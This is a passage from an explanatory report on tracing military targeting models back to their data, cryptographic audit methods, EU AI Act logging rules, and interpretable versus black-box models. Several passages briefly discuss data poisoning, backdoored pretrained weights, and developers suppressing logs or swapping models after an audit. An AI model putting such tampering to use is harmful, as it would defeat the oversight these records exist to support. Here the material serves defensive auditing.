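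Designers can also make the limits of a system's behaviour predictable while keeping its individual moves unpredictable. A drone's owner needs to know that it will stay inside a ten-kilometre square and will not attack vehicles with a red cross. Within those limits, the drone can choose its route at random, so even someone who has read the code cannot predict where it will be in an hour. Cryptographers have worked this way since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The drone's random route and the position of the square correspond to the key.

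Random variation does not work for everything. The features a network uses to recognize a tank can't vary at random without making the network less accurate, so its blind spots remain until someone retrains it. It helps to keep those blind spots secret and to correct them quickly, which may be why the directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly. But the owner has to find the blind spots before the enemy does, and that requires testers with full access.

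Limiting disclosure to cleared personnel therefore answers most of the objection, provided there are enough of them and they are independent of the programme they examine. Allies, host countries and the public have to rely on them. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this work. The director's office sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons and for the data that programmes collect after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff.

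## Tracing a targeting model back to its data

The US principle that military AI should be "traceable" does not list the records a programme must keep. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for such a list in the lower-level instructions that Pentagon programme offices follow when buying software. They found plenty on security and testing, but no clear requirement to link a fielded model to its training data.

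### An imaginary programme and twenty documents

The Department of Defense buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In the planning phase, a programme office writes strategies for testing, cybersecurity, data rights and long-term support. In the execution phase, it builds and releases the software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis asked whether official guidance specifies what those strategies should include when the software contains a machine learning model.

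The study used policy scenario analysis because studying real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal files. In this method, researchers invent a programme, walk it through the rules and note what the team must do at each step. The imaginary programme, "Targeting AI", combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment in the field, where the data link is poor or broken. The study put a second imaginary programme through the same steps, a flight planner that works out fuel-efficient routes and has no learned parts. If the guidance failed both programmes, the fault would lie with the pathway in general, whereas a failure only for Targeting AI would be specific to AI.

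Lugo and Davis graded the guidance in about twenty documents, ranging from binding instructions to advisory frameworks, on five concerns. "Explicit" means a document gives a direct order, assigns a role, sets a trigger for a decision or specifies content. "Partial" means a relevant plan or general software guidance exists but lacks the detail to manage the risk in a repeatable way. "Absent" means the team finds nothing useful.

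| Concern | Grade for Targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum content on provenance, label quality or dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice sits in supplementary documents that a team may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model, software and deployed settings |
| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | No thresholds for detecting declining performance or for retraining |
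| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review gate |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five. Ordinary version control can trace a release of that program, but it was not designed to link the datasets and weights that Targeting AI also depends on.

The third grade, "Partial", covers both cybersecurity and traceability, but the instructions are much stronger on cybersecurity. They require continuous testing, checks on suppliers and a written account of what a breach would cause. They do not clearly require what Lugo and Davis call a "release-level provenance artifact", a single record for each release that links the data versions, training settings, weights, outside components and deployed configuration. "Partial" therefore looks generous for traceability alone.

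One author, who has experience of defence acquisition, did all the grading, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have agreed. The two authors compiled their list of documents in November 2025, before Hegseth's strategy created a board that can waive any such rule not based on statute. Programmes may also keep better records than the rules require. The study is good evidence that the rules do not guarantee that a model can be traced back to its data, but it does not measure how many programmes lack such a trace.

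Lugo and Davis explain what this gap could mean after a targeting failure. An attacker may have exploited a flaw in the code. Someone may have poisoned the training data by planting examples that teach the model an error, or tampered with the model itself. An outside component, such as a software library or a pretrained model, may have been bad when it arrived. The team may be unable to tell which of these happened, yet each needs a different remedy. If it retrains on the same poisoned dataset, the fault will probably return. It also cannot confidently go back to an earlier version, because it does not know which version was sound.

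### Nine links from requirement to decision

Lugo and Davis recommend making a provenance chain mandatory but do not lay one out in full. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) covers much of what the chain would contain, listing the data and model records that developers should save. The table below extends this list to records from when the model is in use, for a network that recognises rocket launchers in drone images.

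| Link | What the team stores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Numbered text with its version and author | What should the system recognise, and in what conditions? |
| Dataset version | Images, sources, collection dates, reasons for exclusions, each cleaning step | Did the training data include farm lorries? |
| Labels | Each label, who assigned it and when, and every later change | Who called this lorry a launcher? |
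| Training run | Code, settings, random seed, software versions, dataset identifier | Could someone repeat the training? |
| Weights | The file of numbers and the run that produced it | Is this the model that the testers approved? |
| Deployed build | Weights, code, outside components and settings on each drone | What was running on that drone? |
| Input | Image and sensor readings, with time and place | What did the network receive? |
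| Output | Category, score, warning threshold and build identifier | What did it recommend, and how strongly? |
| Human decision | What the screen showed, who decided what, and when | Did a person accept the recommendation? |

Each record has to identify the one before it. The output log identifies the build, the build identifies the weights, the weights identify the training run, and the run identifies the dataset. If the log lists only "version 14" and two teams each have a version 14, the output can't be traced any further, however good the older records are.

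Suppose the network gives a grain lorry a score of 0.91 as a launcher, and an operator approves a strike. The decision record shows that the operator accepted the recommendation, but not how much thought went into it. An investigator runs the stored image through an archived copy of the approved build. If the archived copy gives 0.12, something on the drone differed from the release. The investigator then compares the drone's files with the archived ones. Different weights suggest a tampered model, and different code suggests an exploit. If the files are identical, the attacker may have altered the program only in the drone's memory, or the hardware may have failed.

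If the archived copy also gives 0.91, the model already had the fault when it was released, and the investigator works backwards through the training run to the data. If one account labelled forty lorries as launchers in a single night, that would suggest poisoning. If the data look clean but the team started from someone else's pretrained weights, the investigator should suspect the supplier. The records may also show no attack. The dataset may have contained only three grain lorries, none with a tarpaulin over its load. Lugo and Davis do not include ordinary error of this kind in their list of four causes, but an investigator should expect to see it often.

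A label can be correct when someone assigns it and wrong by the time of a strike, as reportedly happened with the Iranian girls' school that US forces hit. The list by Vonderhaar and colleagues includes the annotator and the date of labelling. For fixed sites, a team would also need the date someone last confirmed the label.

The later links are the hardest to keep in combat. Video at five megabits per second fills about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, and the scenario in the acquisition study assumes a connection too weak to transmit it. An attack drone that flies into its target also destroys its own recorder, unlike a car, whose crash log normally survives the crash. A team might have to transmit only the frame behind each recommendation, with the score and the build identifier.

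### Hashes and Merkle trees

The chain is of little use if someone can edit it without detection after an accident. Engineers guard against this with cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A technician can therefore check that a drone carries the approved weights by hashing the file on board and comparing the result with the stored hash.

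With millions of records, a team would rather protect one hash than millions. A Merkle tree combines them in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In this example the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters:

```
A  image 0412 added on 3 March                  → 9c1e
B  image 0412 labelled "lorry" by annotator 12  → 47ab
C  training run 31 used image 0412              → e05d
D  run 31 produced weights file v14             → 1b88

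AB    = hash(9c1e + 47ab)  → 63f0
CD    = hash(e05d + 1b88)  → a7c2
root  = hash(63f0 + a7c2)  → 5d19
```

Suppose someone later changes "lorry" to "launcher" in record B. The record's hash is no longer 47ab, so AB is no longer 63f0, and the root is no longer 5d19. Anyone who kept the original root can see that something in the set has changed.

The tree also lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. To verify B, the auditor needs record B, the hash of A (9c1e), the hash CD (a7c2) and the original root (5d19). The auditor hashes B, then combines the result with 9c1e and then with a7c2, which should give 5d19. Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a set of a million records needs about twenty hashes.

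All this depends on keeping the root where the team cannot replace it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) puts its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger in which each block contains the hash of the one before. A classified programme could instead store its roots with an independent test office. A SHA-256 root is only 32 bytes, so even a drone with a very poor link could send one every few minutes. If someone later recovered the drone's recorder, investigators could check its log against those roots.

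A matching root proves that nobody has altered the records since the team lodged it, but not that the records were true or complete to begin with. If annotator 12 mistook a launcher for a lorry, the tree preserves the mistake. If a developer never logged a failed test, the root still matches because the test never had a hash. And if the team lodges the root a month after an accident, it could have altered any of the records during that month.

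### Following single images through training

Most record-keeping tools track whole datasets and model versions. Chen and colleagues built FG-Trac, which attaches to an existing training program and tracks each example. It records whether the example was used for training, validation or testing, when the program processed it, and which model version resulted. It then combines these logs into Merkle trees.

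FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example influenced a given output. It uses an existing method, TracInCP, which works from copies of the model saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method calculates the gradient for the training example and the gradient for the example under study. It multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products:

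```
influence of A on B = sum over checkpoints of [gradient for A · gradient for B]
```

With only two weights, the gradients might be (2, 1) and (3, −1), which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The result is positive, so a training step on the first example would also have reduced the error on the second, whereas a negative result would mean the step increased that error.

Chen and colleagues first tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. One randomly chosen photograph of a deer had influence scores of about 9 to 12 on other deer photographs and about −1.6 on those of frogs, cats and horses. They then tested it on two sets of brain scans, ABIDE (871 people, for autism) and ADHD-200 (582 people, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder).

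| Dataset | Time per training pass, without → with FG-Trac | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.31 s → 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE | 0.53 s → 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 | 0.28 s → 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

Accuracy barely changed on any of the three, and neither did the brain-scan models' prediction time. Memory use rose by about 3 per cent on the photographs and 8 per cent on the scans. The photograph log takes up about 20 kilobytes per image after a hundred passes, so a million training images would need about 20 gigabytes, which a defence programme could easily store. The brain-scan results are less reassuring. The logs take up roughly a megabyte per person, and training took two to three times as long.

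Influence scores take the most computation, because the amount rises with the number of examples, checkpoints and weights. Scoring one disputed output against a million training images at ten checkpoints takes at least ten million gradient calculations, about as many as ten extra passes through the data. That seems practical after a fatal error, but probably not for every output. Chen and colleagues tested only small datasets on a single graphics processor, so the computation needed for a large targeting model is unknown.

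For the grain lorry, such scores could point an investigator to the training images that contributed most to the 0.91. The scores would only be leads to check, because the method samples just a few moments of training. The Merkle proof that FG-Trac attaches to each score shows that nobody has changed the score, but does not show whether the estimate was right.

The system also has a screen where people can look up their own data. One participant in the ADHD study could learn that their scan had pushed the model in a helpful direction for 22 other people and an unhelpful direction for 36, with a net score of 7,486.968. An engineer might be able to interpret that score, but the participant probably could not. FG-Trac also has a privacy weakness, because it replaces each person's identity with its plain SHA-256 hash. An outsider with a list of likely identities could hash them all and look for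 matches. Adding a secret random number before hashing would prevent this.

Chen and colleagues recomputed the Merkle roots for every run and all of them matched, which confirms that the record-keeping works when nobody interferes. They acknowledge that FG-Trac does not address operators who bypass or suppress logging before the system commits the records, and suggest secure hardware as a remedy. This weakness matters when the developer itself is under investigation, because it has both a motive to suppress logging and the access to do so.

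### Can records show that a model is interpretable?

Vonderhaar and colleagues instead use provenance to test requirements like "the model shall be interpretable", which is hard to test because it names no quantity to measure. They propose breaking it down into requirements that a tester can check, such as "the pipeline shall save the training dataset" and "the pipeline shall save the preprocessing steps". They count the interpretability requirement as met if the team has saved everything on the list.

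They tried this on two models. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to points. They used Excel to remove the blank entries from the saved records, rescale the inputs and calculate the line, which matched the one from the original program. The second was a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income from features such as age, education and weekly working hours. They could not reproduce its behaviour from the records. Instead, they saved counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to change to change the output, and used these to sketch the region where the model predicts a high income.

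Vonderhaar and colleagues conclude that the approach worked for both the regression and the classifier. The regression result is sound but shows reproducibility more than interpretability, since anyone can read the equation of a line without knowing where the data came from. The classifier remained a black box with post-hoc explanations added. A team could save everything on the list for a network with a hundred million weights and still not know how it reaches an answer. Calling the interpretability requirement "verified" in that case would mislead a buyer.

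The list is still useful as a test of traceability. An item such as "the pipeline shall save the preprocessing steps" is the kind of concrete, testable requirement that Directive 3000.09 calls for. However, existing tools may not fully support such requirements. Vonderhaar and colleagues found that common tracking software did not handle records such as preprocessing steps and feature choices. Even in the more flexible library they chose, they had to file preprocessing steps under model parameters, where an investigator might not look.

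### Proving compliance without disclosure

Developers often refuse to open their records because the weights are trade secrets or the data are confidential. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe ZKMLOps, a system they built for using such proofs in machine learning audits.

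In one example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank first commits to the model by giving the auditor a hash of it. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for functions that do not reduce to these. In symbols, the calculation is C(x, w) = y, where x is the public input, w the secret weights and y the output. The bank then proves that it knows some w that fits both the equation and the hash. The auditor can check the proof without learning any of the weights.

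The method is slow. On an Apple workstation, a model with 110 parameters produced a score in 4.7 millionths of a second, but proving that score took 0.6 seconds, about a hundred thousand times as long. Checking the proof took 0.16 seconds, and the proof was 33 kilobytes. Proving took 0.74 seconds for a network with 7,800 parameters, and about 7.8 seconds for each of five versions of an image network with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters. Those five times hardly differ because the software padded all five calculations to the same size, so they don't show how proving time would grow for an image network a hundred times larger.

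Scaramuzza and colleagues compare some methods that take less computation than proving every output. A developer can prove a random sample of outputs and protect the rest only with a chain of hashes. At one proof per thousand outputs, they estimate that this takes an average of about 1.5 milliseconds per output for the smallest model, although their stream of 300 inputs was too short to test such a low rate properly. Earlier work they cite found that running a model in a secure area inside a processor takes between 1.05 and about 2.1 times as long as normal. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor examines one output and may want to check the proof again months later.

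After a disputed strike, for example, an army could prove to an ally that the approved model gave the lorry a score of 0.91, without handing over weights that would help an enemy find the model's blind spots. The proof would be evidence that no one had swapped the model, but it would not show that the approved model worked well.

Another weakness is what Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". The proof covers only the file whose hash the developer committed to, so a dishonest developer could keep producing proofs about that file while running another in service. They compare the general danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. Closing the gap requires a way to verify which software is actually running, such as secure hardware on each drone. The trials also covered only the step from input to output, so they did not test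 whether proofs could feasibly cover a targeting model's data, labels and training. Other researchers have built proof systems for training, which Scaramuzza and colleagues think could be plugged into theirs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

None of these techniques is mandatory for a US targeting programme. The European Union's AI Act does impose record-keeping duties, but on civil systems, and the strictest apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the AI covered by Annex I, which is used in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

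Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the documentation should describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and the processes used for training, testing and validation. Providers must keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

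The European Commission's *Article 12* separately requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input behind each match, and who verified the result.

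This list covers most of the last three links in the chain. It omits the model version, though a provider could log that too, and it requires logging the input only when the search finds a match. If an army used the list for a targeting system, it could investigate the lorry that the network mistook for a launcher, but it might have no image of the launcher that the network missed.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late.

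| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is a public body or a private company. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that legislators excluded these systems because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework for defence. International law limits what a strike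 may hit, but it contains no rules on dataset versions or log files, so the exclusion leaves record-keeping to each state.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same vehicle-recognition software to an army and a police force, the police version may still fall under the Act. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice, so the boundary is uncertain. A supplier to both markets may find it simplest to build the logging once and include it in every version, and a defence ministry could ask for it by contract.

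### What a complete record leaves unexplained

Even a team with all nine links might not be able to explain why the network misclassified the grain lorry. It could repeat the training and get a score of 0.91 again without learning whether the network had reacted to the lorry's shape or its tarpaulin. Good records do make it easier to investigate, because the team can cover the tarpaulin in the original image, run the same build again and see whether the score falls. This gives a post-hoc explanation of the model that made the error, with the usual weaknesses of such explanations.

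Programmes that build on foundation models, which a company trains on broad data for others to adapt, rarely receive the training data. Vonderhaar and colleagues include the history of pretraining in their list only "if applicable and available". When it is unavailable, the buyer can trace the model back only to a finished file of weights. A hash can confirm that this is the file the supplier sent, but it cannot show whether someone poisoned the data before the supplier trained the model.

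Lugo and Davis warn that pretrained weights can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. They call for an AI bill of materials, which would list a model's datasets and training settings as well as its software components. European civil law now partly provides for this. Under the amended Act, the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The clause does not specifically require training data, and it does not apply to military purchases.

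A defence ministry can write similar terms into its own contracts, although a supplier with many civilian customers may prefer to lose the sale. If the supplier refuses, the ministry can keep full records from the day the file arrives and test the model as thoroughly as time allows. Hegseth's plan to field new models within 30 days of their public release would leave little time for testing. A buyer that reaches the model only through the supplier's servers has no file to hash. Unless the supplier provides independent proof, the buyer has to trust the supplier's assurance that the model in use is the one that passed the tests.

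## Pneumonia risk models: accuracy against interpretability

A team with complete records of a neural network may still be unable to explain the network's errors. An interpretable model avoids this problem but may make more errors. Much of the debate about how many more errors to expect goes back to a hospital project in the mid-1990s.

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each variable by one weight and adds up the results.

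### The asthma rule

The researchers had also tried a system that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

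The networks had learned from the same patients, so the researchers assumed they had learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatics. They rejected the networks because the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received prompt and aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it.

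### One curve for each variable

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died, with 46 variables for each, such as age, temperature and blood test results. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Because logistic regression has one weight per variable, each extra year of age must change a patient's score by the same amount, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

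```
score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + f46(x46)
probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^−score)
```

If x1 is the patient's age, f1(x1) is the height of the age curve at that age. The baseline b is the same for everyone. The effect of one variable can also depend on another. In this dataset, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. An extended version, GA2M, therefore adds terms for selected pairs, such as f(age, cancer), each of which a doctor can view as a heat map. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model uses ten of them, so it consists of 56 graphs.

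A doctor can read these graphs one at a time. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The temperature curve adds at least 1 point above 41.5°C. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. For an 86-year-old patient with a temperature of 42°C and no other factors that change the score, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30 per cent.

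Suppose this patient has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.4 (an invented figure). The score falls to −1.25 and the risk to 22 per cent. A doctor who knows about the intensive care can set the asthma graph to zero, which returns the risk to 30 per cent, or redraw it to add 0.4, which raises the risk to 39 per cent. The other graphs stay the same, and nobody has to retrain the model.

The graphs also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero for any normal rate, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero.

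Doctors can read the model's age curve without knowing why it has that shape. The risk jumps slightly at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently or because of an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes. A doctor who edits a curve because it looks wrong could therefore remove a real effect.

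A model's size also limits how thoroughly people can check it. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables and more than 4,000 graphs. Nobody is likely to study them all, so the software sorts the graphs by how much each contributes to one patient's score. This works well for explaining why a patient's risk is high, but a doctor who looks only at the top of the list, where the factors that raise the risk appear, would miss an error like the asthma rule, which lowers it.

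### What the gap means for 1,000 patients

Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the second task, they compared patients who returned to hospital with those who did not.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
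|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M has the highest score in the table for pneumonia and nearly ties for the highest on the other task, but the table doesn't include neural networks. Caruana and colleagues say the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset, which would put them at roughly 0.863. The GA2M therefore came close to the networks but probably did not beat them.

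AUC alone does not show how many patients a hospital would misjudge. That depends on the threshold for admission and on how the scores are distributed. One simple assumption is that the scores of those who die and those who survive follow two bell curves of equal width, in which case the AUC determines how far apart the curves are. Suppose the hospital sets each model's threshold so that it admits 20 per cent of the patients who would survive. Of 1,000 patients, about 109 die and 891 survive, so it admits about 178 survivors whichever model it uses. The models differ in how many of the 109 they catch:

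| Model | AUC | Deaths caught | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 78 | 31 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 81 | 28 |

The better of the readable models catches about three more patients in every 1,000. The gap was much wider on the project's other pneumonia dataset, where the networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. With the same threshold rule and death rate, the network would catch about 82 of the 109 and logistic regression about 63. Choosing logistic regression to protect against errors that nobody could count could therefore have meant missing about 19 more high-risk patients per 1,000. That choice is less obviously right than the asthma story makes it seem.

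These figures also measure accuracy against recorded deaths, which depended on the treatment patients received. Asthmatics in the test data survived unusually often, just like those in the training data. If a doctor corrects the asthma graph, the model's AUC will probably fall even though the model has become safer to use.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes, and that this usually does not require sacrificing accuracy. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy must be traded for interpretability when the data consist of meaningful variables. She also criticises a well-known chart of this trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, for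 not being based on data.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Having more inputs also leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

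COMPAS is a weak test of the trade-off, because experts designed it by hand and its formula is opaque mainly because it is kept secret. Rudin adds, though, that standard machine learning methods predict new arrests no better than interpretable ones. A stronger example is Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, different methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the method did.

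Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The argument is plausible, but a particular dataset may not have a large Rashomon set, and even if it does, people may not be able to find the readable model in it.

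The search can be hard because it has to balance accuracy against simplicity. For rule lists, the software looks for the list that minimises

```
share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules
```

The person who sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. With λ = 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm that produced the three-rule list uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

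Rudin proposes two laws. The stricter would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The stricter law would lead to disputes over what counts as "equally well". The pneumonia networks, for instance, may have outperformed the GA2M by about 0.005. The milder law seems better because it gives buyers the accuracy figure they need to decide. It also resembles the performance-based reading of "to the greatest extent possible".

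### Tables of meaningful variables

Rudin's claim about tables had more support in 2018 than it does now. In one ranking from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of prediction methods for tables, ordinary neural networks and boosted trees ranked highest after being tuned separately for each dataset. Models pretrained on very large numbers of tables, often synthetic, have since overtaken them. A hospital can give such a model the records of past patients and of a new patient, and the model makes a prediction for the new patient without any change to its weights.

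*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 entries on TabArena's 51 datasets. Pretrained models take almost all of the top 20 places, and none of the top 39 entries is an additive model. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own pretrained model, gives a win rate of 96 per cent against the best conventional method for a version that uses extra computation on each prediction. The standard version has 220 million weights, so nobody can read it as a doctor can read 56 graphs.

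These rankings, however, count every win equally, even when the margin is tiny. Prior Labs found that most of the remaining gap to a rival on another measure came from two datasets on which both models had an AUC above 0.997. Very simple models also win sometimes. Cheng and colleagues report that on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark that includes predictions for new groups and later dates, tuned linear models beat other methods in 29 per cent of comparisons on tasks that involve predicting categories and 17 per cent on tasks that involve predicting numbers. Prior Labs acknowledges that conventional neural networks remain ahead of its model on the new groups, the later dates and the largest tables. A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere will use it in conditions much like the new-group tests, because its patients are a new group to the model.

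Additive models do better on small tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for predicting a number from tables with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten variables. An older version of TabPFN had the best average rank, at 1.63. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a successor to the 2015 models, came second at 2.26, ahead of the popular black box XGBoost at 3.30. Caruana co-wrote the paper. The EBM's result partly depended on TabPFN, which Jia and colleagues used to find the combinations of two or three variables worth including. This is a sensible use of a black box, since the model that makes the predictions remains readable.

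Other recent work also finds small performance gaps between interpretable and black-box models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two datasets and performed slightly worse on a third.

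There is a further trade-off among the readable models themselves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs in models like the EBM are often so irregular that an expert cannot check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative uses 15 graphs, each limited to a single smooth hill or valley over two variables. The results show how much the cost of simplicity varies from one dataset to another:

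| Model | Error on bicycle-sharing data (lower is better) | AUC on diabetes data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 142 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single curves only | 100 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49 | 0.831 |
| Koike's 15 simple graphs | 66 | 0.824 |

For diabetes, a team could choose the simplest model and lose almost no accuracy. On the bicycle data, the simplest model has nearly three times the error of the best one here, because the variables interact strongly. A team can't tell from a general ranking of models which situation it is in, so it has to build both simple and complex models on its own data and compare them.

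### Images, sound and text

Images are different because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A mine can appear anywhere in a sonar image, so an operator would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel's brightness. Deep networks build their own features from the pixels, but nobody has named or checked those features. These networks can still be more accurate, as in the dummy-mine trial described earlier.

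Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks networks can still be partly interpretable. One design adds a layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities. It uses these matches to calculate its answer, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they derive from.

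This is an improvement, but it gives the user much less than an additive model does. A deep network still calculates each similarity, so the user can see that it matched two heads but not whether it relied on their colour, their outline or the leaves behind them. But the design could expose crude errors. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine. If the closest match to a new X-ray were a printed label, a radiologist would probably notice.

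Engineers can sometimes turn text into a table first. The model that predicted returns to hospital used summaries of doctors' notes among its variables, and the New York project drew on written repair reports. Engineers can do the same with sound, for example by measuring the pitch and rhythm of a ship's propeller. This approach depends on experts knowing in advance what to measure, and it discards the rest of the recording or text. Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth therefore applies mostly to tables. The trade-off is harder to avoid for images and other raw data, which many military systems use.

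### Is validated accuracy enough?

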